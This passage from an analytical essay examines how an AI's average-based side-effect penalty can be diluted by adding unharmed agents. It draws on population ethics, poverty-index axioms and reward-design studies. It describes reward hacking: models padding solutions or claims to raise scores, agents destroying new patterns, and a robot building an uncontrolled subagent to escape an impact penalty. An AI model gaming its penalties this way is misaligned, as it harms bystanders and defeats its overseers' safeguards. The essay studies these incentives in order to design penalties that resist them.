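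The designer who averages because any bystander might be the one who suffers is using a similar argument, but it supports admitting the ninety new victims. An observer who might be anyone in the kitchen expects to lose 1.9 points if the AI admits ninety students who lose 1 point each, and 9.09 points if it admits one who loses nothing. Choosing the larger group is sensible for someone who might be a newcomer, but the ten original bystanders know they aren't. Whether Parfit or Nebel is right about nonexistence doesn't matter here, because the ten already exist.

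In defending the average view, Nebel proposes that what someone has most reason to do depends only on the people whose well-being their choice affects. This excludes people whose well-being is the same in every available option, so the ancient Egyptians no longer count. If a couple can have no children, two children or three, each child would have a well-being of 10, and nobody else is affected, Nebel's view permits any of the three options. The average is 10 with two or three children, and with none there is no average to compare.

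Nebel's rule would stop a robot from diluting its penalty by admitting existing people. A person whose well-being differs between any two of the available options counts in the comparison of all of them, so unlocking the door doesn't change whether a student from another floor is in the average. The rule would not stop a robot from diluting its penalty by creating agents, because it also counts people who exist in only some of the options. Suppose the robot can do nothing, cause the standard harm, or cause the harm and create ninety unharmed agents. The nine bystanders who lose nothing in any option drop out. The average loss is then 100 if the robot only does the harm and 100/91, or 1.1, if it also creates the agents. Nebel's rule would therefore raise the penalty for the harm tenfold, but the robot could remove almost all of it by creating agents.

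Nebel accepts a similar result for a parent. Someone with a well-being of 4 could have a child with a well-being of 6, but doing so would lower their own to 3. The average would rise from 4 to 4.5, so average utilitarianism favors having the child, although the parent is worse off and nobody else gains, since the child would otherwise not exist. Nebel suggests that people may morally put their own interests first, within limits, so the parent could still decline. That helps when the person who would be worse off is also the one who decides, but a bystander whose food the robot ruins doesn't get to decide.

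Grill keeps the average but divides the population into groups by date of birth. The value of a population is then

average well-being of people born in year 1 + average for year 2 + average for year 3, and so on

Ancient Egyptians can no longer affect whether a child born today improves the outcome. A similar penalty could group agents by when they arrived, average the losses in each group and add the averages. In the standard case, the original ten have an average loss of 10. Ninety unharmed newcomers form a second group with an average of 0, so the penalty stays at 10. If the newcomers lose 1 point each, the penalty rises to 11, which gives the AI a reason not to harm them. The drawback is that members of small groups count for more. A lone newcomer's loss of 10 points adds as much to the penalty as the original victim's loss of 100.

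Tarsney and colleagues argue that Grill's view doesn't really escape the Egyptology objection. An ancient Mesoamerican's decision to have a child would still depend on how well off the Egyptians of her own time were, although neither people could know that the other existed. They consider a different flaw decisive. In their example, three people each lose 1 point and one of them is born later, which raises the sum of averages from 37 to 45 although everybody is worse off. Statisticians call this effect the Okie paradox, after Will Rogers's joke that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states.

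A grouped penalty has this flaw if the AI can move agents between groups. Suppose the groups are two rooms with three people in total. The AI can leave everyone where they are or move one person to the other room, which would make all three people lose another point.

| What the AI does | First room | Second room | Sum of average losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves nobody | Losses of 0 and 10, average 5 | Loss of 20 | 25 |
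| Moves one person | Loss of 1 | Losses of 11 and 21, average 16 | 17 |

The person who moves has lost more than the first room's average but less than the second's, so both averages fall. Grouping people by a past arrival date prevents this, because the AI can't change when someone arrived.

### Whole outcomes and particular bystanders

An average utilitarian who prefers a world with ninety extra contented people can point out that the extra people's lives are part of the outcome. Grill makes a good case that a high average shows the population is generally doing well, while a high total might come from excellent lives or just from a very large number of people. Similarly, a low average loss after ninety unaffected visitors arrive shows that most people in the kitchen are fine. But the designer wanted to protect the students who already cooked there, and one of them has still lost 100 points.

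A moral theory also has to compare populations with different members, such as a future with ten billion people and one with twenty billion, which a designer can usually avoid doing. Greaves describes proofs that no theory can satisfy all the conditions in any of several sets, even though each condition seems compelling on its own. The robot chef's ten bystanders exist whether or not it takes the shortcut, so its designer can compare each person's situation with that person's baseline.

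The difficulty returns when an AI's effects last long enough to reach people who aren't born yet. A system that manages a town's reservoir for fifty years will affect residents who can't be on any list of names written today, and its decisions may influence how many of them there are.

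## Can any measure ignore population size and still resist dilution?

Economists who measure poverty have met the same problem. They set a poverty line, the income below which a person counts as poor, and define a person's shortfall as how far their income falls below it. A shortfall works like a loss because it is zero for everyone above the line, however rich. The most common measure, the headcount ratio, is the share of the population below the line, so it falls when people who aren't poor join the population.

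The International Poverty Centre's *Headcount Poverty Comparisons* (2005) gives an example with two people, one earning 1,000 rupees and the other 3,000, and a poverty line of 2,000. The headcount ratio is 50%. If three more people who earn 3,000 rupees join them, the ratio falls to 20%, although the poor person still earns 1,000.

In real populations, the share and the number of poor people often move in opposite directions. *Population Growth and Poverty Measurement* (Chakravarty, Kanbur and Mukherjee, 2002) reports that the number of people living on less than two dollars a day rose from 2.5 billion in 1987 to 2.8 billion in 1998, while their share of the world's population fell from 61.0% to 56.1%. In Ghana, the share fell by about one percentage point a year between 1987 and 1991, but the number rose because the population was growing faster. The World Bank and the IMF cited the falling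 share as a success for the policies they had recommended, while critics of those policies could see more poor people in the streets. Nobody had added people to improve these statistics, but the arithmetic is the same when an AI adds unaffected agents to lower its average side-effect penalty.

### Adding people who are not poor

Hassoun (2010), in *Another Mere Addition Paradox?*, proposes the "no mere addition" axiom, which says that merely adding a person who isn't poor should not reduce measured poverty. If the newcomer gives money to the poor, poverty would fall because of the gift, not the addition. The axiom is weaker than the focus axiom because it allows measured poverty to rise when such a person is added, while focus requires it to stay the same.

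Hassoun shows that three well-known families of indices break the axiom. The simplest is the Foster-Greer-Thorbecke family:

index = (sum of everyone's shortfallᵃ) / (number of people)

Each shortfall is a fraction of the poverty line, and economists choose the exponent a. When a is 0, the index is the headcount ratio. When a is 1, it is the average shortfall, which has the same form as an average-based penalty. When a is 2, larger shortfalls get disproportionately more weight. Adding a rich person increases the number of people but leaves the sum unchanged, so the index falls whatever the exponent.

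The Sen index and the Sen-Shorrocks-Thon index also account for inequality. Both multiply the headcount ratio by the average shortfall of the poor and by one plus a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1. The coefficient measures inequality among the poor in the Sen index and inequality in shortfalls across everyone in the Sen-Shorrocks-Thon index.

Hassoun tests the Sen-Shorrocks-Thon index on four small populations in which a person needs 4 units of goods to escape poverty. In population A, two people have 1 unit each and four people have 4. In population B, one of those four has dropped to 3 units. C and D are the same as A and B, but each has two more people who aren't poor.

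| Population | Poor people | All people | Total shortfall | Average shortfall | Sen-Shorrocks-Thon index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.4166 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 7 | 1.17 | 0.4652 |
| C | 2 | 8 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.3281 |
| D | 3 | 8 | 7 | 0.88 | 0.3710 |

Between A and D, one more person becomes poor and none of the poor gains anything, yet the index falls from 0.4166 to 0.3710 because adding the two newcomers lowers it by more than the new poverty raises it.

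The inequality term softens the effect a little, because a population becomes more unequal when more of its members have no shortfall. In another of Hassoun's examples, six people who aren't poor join four who are. The Sen index falls by 60%, from 0.4464 to 0.1786, but the Sen-Shorrocks-Thon index falls by only 46%, to 0.2429. The softening is much smaller when victims are already a small minority. In the standard case, one of ten bystanders has lost 100 points. If that is the most anyone could lose, the Sen-Shorrocks-Thon index is 0.19. Adding ten unharmed agents lowers it to 0.0975, a fall of 49%, compared with 50% for the plain average.

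Squaring losses to give large ones extra weight provides no protection against dilution. In the standard case, the average squared loss is 1,000, and adding ten unharmed agents lowers it to 500.

One could defend these indices as guides to how best to meet people's needs, rather than as descriptions of poverty. Hassoun replies that they would then have a closely related fault. A government following them would have reason to spend money bringing in rich people instead of helping the poor, even if none of the newcomers' wealth reached a poor person. An AI with an average-based penalty has the same reason to unlock the kitchen door before it replaces the food it ruined.

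### Why the requirements conflict

Averaging appeals to the designer because it satisfies replication invariance, meaning that copying a whole population, losses included, leaves the measure unchanged. The same β can therefore work in a building with ten people and in one with ten thousand. Focus, the requirement that adding unaffected agents leave the measure unchanged, would prevent dilution. The designer presumably also wants the measure to rise when another agent suffers the same loss as the existing victims.

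No measure based only on the losses can meet all three requirements. Replication invariance means that one victim and one unharmed agent get the same score as two victims and two unharmed agents. Focus means that removing one of the unharmed agents from the larger group doesn't change its score. Two victims and one unharmed agent therefore score the same as one victim and one unharmed agent, so the second victim adds nothing to the score. With a thousand copies of the original pair, the same steps give a thousand victims the same score as one.

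The economist Subramanian (2002), in *Counting the poor*, traced this kind of contradiction to economists' failure to say whether "the extent of poverty" means poverty relative to population size or poverty as such. A later overview, Subramanian (2012), in *Variable Populations and the Measurement of Poverty and Inequality*, proves that even Hassoun's weaker axiom leads to a contradiction. Write P(v, u) for the score of a population with v victims, who have all lost the same amount, and u unharmed agents. Then

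P(1, 1) ≤ P(1, 2) < P(2, 2) = P(1, 1)

Suppose a group has one victim and one unharmed agent. If another unharmed agent joins, the no mere addition axiom says the score can't fall. If a second victim then joins, sensitivity to the number of victims requires the score to rise. The group now has two victims and two unharmed agents, which is the original group duplicated, so replication invariance requires its score to equal the original score. The original score would therefore have to be lower than itself. Letting the measure rise when unharmed agents join doesn't remove the contradiction, because the argument only needs the score not to fall at that step.

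The conflict also affects choices in which the AI adds nobody. Hassoun and Subramanian (2012), in *An aspect of variable population poverty comparisons*, found replication invariance incompatible with other plausible requirements, including some that concern populations of a fixed size. Suppose an AI could either make all ten bystanders lose 100 points each or spare one of them and make the other nine lose 100 points each. Under replication invariance, a population of ten victims scores the same as a population of nine, because each consists of copies of a single victim. Under focus, adding an unharmed tenth agent to the nine victims doesn't change the score. A measure that satisfies both requirements would therefore give the AI no credit for sparing the tenth bystander.

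A penalty with a fixed maximum runs into a similar difficulty. If no agent can lose more than 100 points, for example, the average loss reaches its maximum of 100 when every agent loses everything. Suppose ten agents have lost everything, so the penalty is at its maximum. By the no mere addition axiom, adding an unharmed agent can't lower it. Adding an eleventh victim should then raise it, but it can't go any higher. Subramanian proves this result for poverty measures that reach their maximum when nobody has any income.

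A penalty can still have an upper limit if total ruin in a small group doesn't reach it. For example, L/(L + 1,000), where L is the total loss across all agents, is always below 1. It equals 0.50 when ten agents lose 100 points each and 0.52 when eleven do, and adding unharmed agents doesn't change it. As the theorem requires, this penalty is not replication invariant.

All these proofs assume what economists call anonymity, meaning that the score depends on how many people lose how much, not on who they are. Averaging over a fixed list of named people avoids the conflict by dropping that assumption, but then the AI gets no penalty for harming anyone who isn't on the list.

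### What different measures give up

The table applies four anonymous measures to the standard case and to three variations of it. In each case, a victim loses 100 points and everyone else loses nothing.

| Measure | One victim among 10 | Whole group copied (2 among 20) | Ten unharmed agents added (1 among 20) | One more bystander harmed (2 among 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 10 | 10 | 5 | 20 |
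| Total loss | 100 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Largest loss | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average loss per victim | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The average violates focus because it falls when unharmed agents join, and the total violates replication invariance because it doubles when every agent and its loss are duplicated. The largest loss satisfies both requirements, but it stays at 100 whether the AI imposes that loss on one agent or many.

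Subramanian (2005), in *Poverty Measurement and Theories of Beneficence*, shows that a measure based on the worst-off person can ignore how poor everyone else is. In one population of a million people, everyone has no income. In another, one person has no income and everyone else has 99 rupees, just below the poverty line of 100. As the exponent in the Foster-Greer-Thorbecke family of poverty indices grows without limit, the index comes to rank populations by the poorest person's income, so it ranks these two as equal.

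Averaging the loss over victims alone stops unharmed people from diluting it, but people with small losses still can. If the AI in the standard case also took 1 point from each of the nine bystanders it had left alone, the total loss would rise to 109, but the average per victim would fall from 100 to 10.9. Subramanian finds the same fault in a poverty index that averages shortfalls over the poor alone. The index is 1 if one person out of a million has nothing and the rest are at the poverty line, but 0.9999 if all million people have a hundredth of a rupee. Parfit uses his torment case to make the same objection to average utilitarianism.

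Subramanian considers most published poverty indices inconsistent about people who aren't poor, because they ignore those people's incomes but let their number affect the result. An average-loss penalty has the same inconsistency. Because a loss is never negative, the robot chef can't lower its penalty by cooking an excellent dinner for a student it hasn't harmed, but it can lower it by letting in another student who gets no dinner at all. If benefits to unharmed people are irrelevant to what the victim has lost, their mere presence seems irrelevant too. Hassoun argues similarly from a remark by Amartya Sen, the economist behind the Sen index, that poverty is a characteristic of the poor.

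### The case for proportions

Economists have a reason to prefer shares to numbers in what the International Poverty Centre describes as the likelihood principle, under which a poverty measure should convey how likely one is to meet a poor person in a given society. The likelihood is 30% in a village where 30 of 100 people are poor and 20% in a town where 40 of 200 are, but the number of poor people alone doesn't show this.

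A related argument uses the veil of ignorance, John Rawls's device of choosing a society without knowing who one will be in it. Hassoun accepts that a person behind the veil might reasonably choose the society with the smaller share of poor people, but she denies that this society must therefore contain less poverty. In her example, two populations each have a hundred poor people, and one then gains a hundred rich people. Its poverty rate drops from 100% to 50%, but she hopes nobody will think that it contains less poverty than before. The converse case also counts against proportions. If a society of a hundred poor people grows to two hundred, all poor, the rate stays at 100%, although twice as many people are in need.

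Supporters of proportions can also point out that rich neighbours make poverty easier to relieve. Hassoun answers with Sen's distinction between the state of the poor and a society's ability to improve it. In the dormitory kitchen, if ten students from another floor each give the victim some food, the victim's loss falls, and so does a penalty on total loss. If they only make tea, the victim is as hungry as before, and the AI has done nothing to deserve a smaller penalty.

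The same goes for a wish to treat small countries fairly when distributing aid. Hassoun argues that a donor may have good reason to favour a small country with a high poverty rate, because it is small and has few resources of its own. That doesn't mean the small country contains more poverty than a large country with a lower rate. Swaziland, for example, might be a poorer country than China even if China contains more poverty.

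Subramanian distinguishes between how poor a society is and how much poverty there is in it. Replication invariance belongs with the former and focus with the latter, which is why combining them leads to contradictions. A designer can likewise ask how dangerous the kitchen is for a person chosen at random, or how much harm the AI has done to the people in it. An average is the right measure for a student deciding where to cook, who needs to know the danger. A side-effect penalty is supposed to be based on the harm the AI has done, which is the same whether or not other students come in.

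*Poverty Without Poverty Line* (Sterck, 2024) goes further in the opposite direction from Hassoun and drops the poverty line. It defines a person's "poorness" as a reference income divided by the person's own income, and averages this over everyone. If the reference is $2.15 a day, the result is the average number of days people need to get $2.15. Sterck asked experts and members of the public to compare someone earning $0.50 a day with someone earning $1.50. About half said the first person was three times poorer, as the new measure implies, and about a quarter said the two were equally poor, as the headcount ratio implies.

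Sterck's survey supports treating poverty as a matter of degree, but it compares individuals, so it doesn't show whether newcomers should lower a total for the whole population. His measure falls steeply when well-off people join. A person with $2.15 a day needs one day to get $2.15. If nine people with $21.50 a day join that person, the average falls to 0.19 days. The measure avoids the inconsistency that Subramanian criticizes, because it counts both a rich person's income and their presence. A designer who followed this example would have a level-based score, which the AI could again improve by making well-off people better off.

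### Compromises between shares and numbers

Chakravarty and colleagues wanted a measure that could give weight to both views. Kundu and Smith had proved in 1983 that no index could satisfy both of them fully along with a standard requirement about transfers of income. (Kundu and Smith's axiom for the proportional view is the opposite of Hassoun's, because it requires poverty to fall whenever someone who isn't poor is added.) Chakravarty and colleagues therefore leave out replication invariance and derive a family of indices of the form

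(sum of weighted shortfalls) − α × w(population)

The function w rises with population; one example is log(1 + population). The constant α sets how much population size matters. When α is 0, the index is a total, so adding people who aren't poor doesn't change it. When α is positive, adding them lowers the index. When α is large enough, the index also falls if the number of poor people grows more slowly than the population, as happened in Ghana.

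With a positive α, an AI that used this compromise as its side-effect penalty could always lower the penalty by adding unaffected agents, even if it had done no harm. An average-based penalty rewards adding them only when there is harm to dilute. Suppose the designer uses the plain total loss, the natural logarithm and an α of 10. Adding ten newcomers who lose nothing to a population of ten bystanders then lowers the penalty by 10 × (log 21 − log 11), or about 6.5 points. The reduction is the same whether the bystanders have lost 100 points, 10,000 or none, so the AI can't halve a very large penalty by doubling the population. With a negative α, the AI would lose points for adding anyone, including people who come to no harm.

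Other compromises multiply a share by a number. Subramanian (2016), in *Inequality, Poverty, Two Invariance Conditions, and a Product Rule*, recommends a formula that Eduardo Arriaga devised in 1970 to measure urbanization. For poverty, the formula multiplies the headcount ratio by the number of poor people. Like a total, the result rises when the numbers of poor and non-poor people both double, but it resists dilution no better than an average. With one victim among ten agents it equals 0.1, and adding ten unharmed agents halves it to 0.05.

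An index from Subramanian's earlier work holds up better:

M = √(number of victims) × (1 + share of victims)

With one victim among ten agents, M is 1.10. Adding ten unharmed agents lowers it to 1.05, and no number of them can bring it below 1. The bracket always lies between 1 and 2, so adding unharmed agents can never remove more than half of the score. M also grows more slowly than a total when a minor harm affects everyone. If a noisy repair disturbs all ten people in one building, M is 6.3, and if it disturbs all ten thousand people in another, M is 200. The second score is about 32 times the first, whereas a total would be a thousand times larger and an average would be the same.

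A drawback of the square root is that each further victim counts for less. Harming one of ten bystanders raises M from 0 to 1.10, but harming a second raises it by only 0.60. M also doesn't measure how much each victim has lost, so a designer would have to add the size of the losses before using it as a penalty.

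## Has dilution been seen where averages are used as targets?

No published experiment appears to have penalized an AI for bystanders' average loss while letting it add bystanders. The nearest evidence comes from training language models, where developers sometimes score a model by an average over the parts of its answer. The model controls how many parts the answer has, so it can change the divisor, as the robot chef can by unlocking the door.

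### Easy steps in mathematical solutions

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a small language model on mathematics problems and had a second model check every step of its solutions. One of the rewards they tried was

reward = 0.4 × (steps judged correct / all steps) + 0.6 × (1 if the checker accepts the answer, otherwise 0)

The first term is 0.4 minus a penalty based on an average. Each step judged wrong counts as a loss of 1, β is 0.4, and n is the number of steps. A trivially easy step adds 1 to n and nothing to the total loss, just as an unaffected added agent does.

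The model learned to break simple operations into many small steps. In one example, a problem that took it 19 steps early in training took 39 steps later, with basic additions spread over several steps. The average number of steps and the reward both rose steadily during training, but this kind of reward produced the lowest accuracy on test problems of the four that Rahman and colleagues compared.

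The changes in penalty were small. For a solution with two wrong steps, going from 19 steps to 39 lowers the penalty from 0.042 to 0.021. But the training method compares sixteen solutions to the same problem and divides the differences in reward by their spread. If the checker accepts all sixteen answers, or rejects them all, their rewards differ only by the share of correct steps, and even a hundredth of a point can determine which solutions training makes more likely.

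This is the closest known case to dilution by an AI, and the model found the trick by trial and error. But averaging may not fully explain the padding. Rahman and colleagues also tried a reward that used the checker's verdict on each step without averaging, and the model padded its solutions even more. The checker missed errors in long solutions, so padding also helped to hide mistakes. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

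A third reward had the opposite result. It gave each correct step 1/n points, and the model learned to put its whole solution into a single step, which earned a full point. Adding steps would have reduced the reward for each step instead of diluting a penalty. An AI that could influence what counts as one bystander might likewise gain from having one bystander counted as several, or several as one, depending on the formula.

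### Trivial claims in factuality scores

Researchers often measure how factual a text is by breaking it into short claims and reporting the share that a reference source supports. FActScore, a well-known measure of this kind, is mostly used on biographies. One minus the score is the average loss per claim, where each unsupported claim counts as 1 and each supported claim as 0.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *CORE* that such scores are easy to raise. They point out that a biography of Joe Biden can get a perfect score by repeating ten times that he is human. To test this weakness, they trained models to write biographies full of either trivial or repeated claims.

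| Model | Normal biographies | Trivial claims | Repeated claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 54.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-2 | – | 82.2% | 35.4% |

When GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, made trivial claims, it scored well above Mistral writing normally. Repetition didn't help GPT-2, presumably because a model must know at least one true fact about a person before repeating it can raise the score.

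These figures compare whole texts. Another experiment by Jiang and colleagues is closer to dilution, because the errors stay in place while more text is added. They took ordinary biographies, turned about half of the supported claims into false ones, and then added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals. If a text makes 100 claims, 54 of them true, and someone falsifies 27 of the true ones, the score falls to 27%, but adding 59 true claims brings it back to 54%. When Jiang and colleagues counted only claims that were informative and didn't repeat each other, padding never raised a corrupted text's score above the original's.

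Padding a text with extra claims raises its average score only if those claims are more reliable than the rest of the text. On medical questions, Mistral's normal answers scored 83.4% and its trivial ones 83.6%, so adding trivial claims would have barely raised the average. Similarly, adding bystanders lowers an AI's average side-effect penalty only if they are less affected than the agents already counted.

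Jiang and colleagues deliberately trained their models to write this way, so their results are weak evidence about whether a model would start padding by itself. There is evidence in both directions. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a model rewarded for writing critiques similar to people's began to repeat identical critiques late in training. Its reward for the critiques rose while its reward for reaching the right verdict fell. The similarity score combined the share of the model's critiques that matched a human one with the share of human critiques that the model covered, so repeating a matching critique could have raised the first share.

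Models rewarded for factual precision have often gone the other way. According to *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), such training tends to make answers shorter and less detailed. Leaving out a doubtful claim raises the share of true ones too, and it is easier than thinking of new claims. The paper therefore proposes a reward that also values detail and relevance. Its main term is

true claims / (1 + all claims)

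The 1 is there to avoid dividing by zero, but it also makes the term equal 1 − (F + 1)/(T + 1), where F is the number of false claims and T is the total number of claims. This treats every text as if it contained one extra false claim. Adding true claims dilutes that extra claim even in a text without errors, which scores 0.91 with ten true claims and 0.95 with twenty.

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained a model with this reward and checked its biographies for filler, meaning true claims that don't address the question. The reward rose with the amount of filler, and 36% of the biographies contained some. But filler was at least as common with the other training methods that produced long answers, and the average number of claims fell slightly, from 27.6 before training to 25.4 after. So the reward favored padding, but there is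 no sign that the model learned to pad because of it.

That negative result is weak evidence, because Amatya and colleagues trained for only about a tenth as long as the original developers. Their measure of filler is also rough. Two of them checked a sample by hand and found that only 55% of the claims the labelling model had rejected as irrelevant were in fact irrelevant.

### Longer wrong answers

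A related flaw affected Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), one of the most widely used methods for training language models to reason. GRPO samples several answers to a question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It then makes the tokens of better answers more likely and those of worse answers less likely. Its original form also divides each answer's adjustment by the answer's length, so an adjustment of −1 comes to −0.01 per token in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, but only −0.001 in one of 1,000 tokens.

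Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argued that this division pushes models towards short right answers and long wrong ones. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on school competition mathematics, once with GRPO and once with a corrected version called Dr. GRPO. Answers kept getting longer under GRPO even after the reward had nearly stopped improving, but not under Dr. GRPO, where wrong answers on five test sets were also substantially shorter, with no loss of accuracy. Liu and colleagues argued that the division caused part of the growth in answer length, which many researchers had taken as a sign that models were learning to reason more deeply.

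Other work supports the finding but suggests a second cause. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reached the same conclusion about length from a separate analysis and its own experiments. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers ran much longer than right ones when a different small model was trained with GRPO. But Dr. GRPO removes both the division by the answer's length and the division by the spread of rewards in the group. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that dividing by the spread of rewards also lengthens answers, and traced the early growth in length entirely to the adjustments that make worse answers less likely. The experiment by Liu and colleagues therefore can't show how much of the extra length came from dividing by length alone.

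By November 2026, teaching material covered the fix. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, explains that with Dr. GRPO a wrong answer "can't dilute its own penalty by rambling".

Liu and colleagues found the same division in five open-source versions of PPO, an older training method whose published formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, in which models learn from blocks of text of a fixed length. Dividing by a constant is harmless there, but the division introduces bias when the model's own output determines the length. A designer would make the same mistake by testing an average-based penalty on a fixed group of bystanders and then deploying it where people come and go.

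Unlike dilution, this flaw does not raise the model's reward. A wrong answer in these experiments earns a reward of 0 however long it is, so a model that planned ahead to maximize its reward would gain nothing by rambling. The division weakens the correction that training applies afterwards. An AI that dilutes an average-based penalty does receive a higher reward, so planners as well as learners have a reason to do it.

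Rahman and colleagues also used GRPO with the division by length, so some of the padding they saw in wrong solutions may have come from the training method rather than their reward.

### Recommenders that change their users

A recommender's accuracy is an average over its users, so it can rise because the recommender predicts better or because it ends up with users who are easier to predict. In an earlier experiment, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, 2020) built a toy news service to study the second possibility. Each type of user visits in proportion to its loyalty. A type becomes more loyal if the top article interests it and less loyal if it doesn't. Seeing an article also increases the type's interest in that article's topic.

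Krueger and colleagues compared ordinary training with population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best. They used 20 learners, compared them every 10 steps, and repeated the experiment 20 times. Population-based training raised accuracy faster but also changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically dominated the service.

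Krueger and colleagues built the drift in users into the simulation, so its appearance is not evidence about real services. They showed that the training method affects how far a system exploits such drift. Population-based training changed the user base more than ordinary training did when the system's accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below. The simulation also differs from dilution because the news service's users developed new interests and visited more or less often, whereas dilution leaves the victim in the group and adds others.

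Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if some behavior would raise the score, "revealed" if the learner would learn that behavior given enough ability and training, and "pursued" if the learner does it. When a penalty is averaged over a list of agents that depends on the outcome, the incentive to dilute it by adding agents is present whenever adding them would raise the AI's score. Whether a particular AI acts on that incentive depends on how it learns. In two simple tests, the researchers found that ordinary learners almost never gave up immediate reward to improve their later circumstances, while learners under population-based training often did, although both were rewarded in the same way.

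### Side-effect penalties that agents can get around

Two studies show that a side-effect penalty can give an AI a reason to change which things exist around it, although neither study's penalty averages over bystanders. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), agents move through a grid containing patterns of living cells, some stable and some that keep appearing at random. The penalty grew with the difference between the current grid and the starting one. Agents trained under it did more damage to the random patterns than agents trained without it, because destroying a new pattern made the grid more like the starting one. These agents gained by removing newcomers, whereas dilution works by adding them.

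The other case is a theoretical analysis of an agent that builds a second agent. Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes a robot that earns a reward for reaching a blue button. The robot's penalty depends on how easily it could reach a red button, compared with a baseline. The short route to the blue button passes close to the red one, which would make the red button easier to reach and incur a penalty. The long route stays at least eight squares from the red button, so it takes more time but incurs no penalty.

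The robot can also build a second robot from parts lying nearby, program it to take the short route, and stay where it is. The first robot gets no nearer to the red button, so there is no penalty, and the reward arrives sooner. If every route passes too close to the button, building the second robot can be the only way to earn the reward without a penalty.

This works only if the first robot gives up control. If the second robot obeyed when the first shouted "go south", the first could reach the red button and the penalty would return. If the penalty is instead for becoming less able to reach the red button, the first robot benefits from a helper that obeys.

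The stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step, offers even less protection. Doing nothing is never penalized under this baseline, so once the first robot has built its helper, it can stand still forever while the helper acts without restriction.

An AI can sometimes get around a penalty on its own abilities by acting through something whose abilities the penalty doesn't measure. Armstrong adds that the robot doesn't strictly need a second agent, because it could restrict its own future movements instead. For example, if it could stop itself from turning, it could walk straight past the red button without ever being able to reach it.

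Dilution also rewards an AI for creating agents, but for a different reason. Armstrong's second robot helps by doing the work outside the penalty, whereas the agents added in dilution need not do anything and help only because the penalty counts them. One helper is enough to avoid Armstrong's penalty, while each agent added in dilution lowers the average a little more. Armstrong's argument is also theoretical and doesn't draw on results from a trained system.

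### A direct test

A small simulation could test dilution directly. Krakovna and colleagues used small gridworlds in 2018 to expose the bad incentives of other penalties, and the same approach would suit an average side-effect penalty.

Suppose two students share a kitchen that a robot has to cross. The short route ruins one student's food, a loss of 12 points for that student. A detour harms nobody but takes 5 points from the robot's score. Four other students, who would lose nothing, are waiting outside. The robot can admit them one at a time, giving up a set number of points for each. At the end, the robot receives a penalty equal to the average loss among the students in the kitchen.

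If the robot admits nobody, it takes the detour, because the short way carries a penalty of 6. The experimenter then varies how many points the robot loses for admitting a student. In theory, the robot switches to the short way once it loses less than 1 point per student.

| Cost of each newcomer | Best route | Newcomers admitted | Average loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Detour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
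| 1.5 | Detour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | Short way | 2 | 3.0 | 12 |
| 0.5 | Short way | 3 | 2.4 | 12 |
| 0.1 | Short way | 4 | 2.0 | 12 |

The experimenter should report the total loss beside the average. In the last three rows, the average loss falls from 3 to 2 as admission gets cheaper, although the same student loses 12 points each time. Someone who saw only the average might think the robot was becoming more careful.

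For comparison, a second group of robots would have the same door, but their penalty would be averaged over only the original two students. These robots should take the detour and leave the door shut in every version of the test. If they admit students anyway, the cause is something other than the penalty, such as random exploration.

A program that calculates the best plan exactly would reproduce the table, but that would only confirm the arithmetic. It remains an open question what a learning system would do, and it could easily miss the opportunity. Suppose admitting a student takes 0.8 points from the robot's score. A robot that always takes the detour then loses 0.8 points if it only admits a student, loses 1 point if it only switches to the short way, and gains at most 0.4 points if it does both. A robot that changes one habit at a time may never discover that gain.

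The test therefore needs a second version without the detour, so that the harm always happens. Admitting the first student then raises the robot's score if the deduction for doing so is below 2 points, and the robot can discover this in a single step. If robots admit students in this version but not in the original, the incentive exists in the original but is hard for them to find. If they admit nobody in either version, the experimenter should check whether they ever tried the door before concluding that they resist dilution.

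Language models could take the same test in words. One group would read the penalty rule before acting, and another would only see its score after each attempt. In Vaid's experiments, a sentence about how the system accepts code made cheating much more common, which suggests that the first group would be more likely to open the door.

SafeLife, the game used in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), could provide a larger test without much new programming. Its agents can create or destroy a living cell on any adjacent square. The side-effect score compares the green patterns at the end with how they would have developed naturally, and disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4 points. An experimenter could divide that score by the number of living cells at the end, penalize agents for the result, and see whether they start growing cells that serve no purpose except lowering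 the penalty.

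## Which repairs stop dilution, and what does each cost?

A designer can try to stop dilution by changing the penalty's formula or fixing one of its inputs. The table applies six repairs to the standard case, in which one of ten bystanders has lost 100 points, and then adds ten newcomers. The newcomers lose nothing in the third column and 1 point each in the fourth. β is 1 throughout.

| Penalty based on | Standard case | Ten unharmed newcomers | Ten newcomers who lose 1 each |
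|---|---|---|---|
| Average over everyone present (no repair) | 10 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Total loss | 100 | 100 | 110 |
| Largest loss | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average over the worst-off fifth | 50 | 25 | 25.75 |
| Average over victims only | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Average over a fixed list of people | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Everyone's losses divided by the starting number | 10 | 10 | 11 |

Adding unharmed agents still dilutes the average over the worst-off fifth, and adding slightly harmed agents dilutes the average over victims. The other four repairs prevent dilution, but each has a drawback.

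### Adding up the losses

Using the total penalty instead of the average stops dilution, because adding unaffected agents doesn't lower a total. But the total can grow with the number of agents affected, so a penalty weight that works in a small kitchen can stop the AI from acting in a large building.

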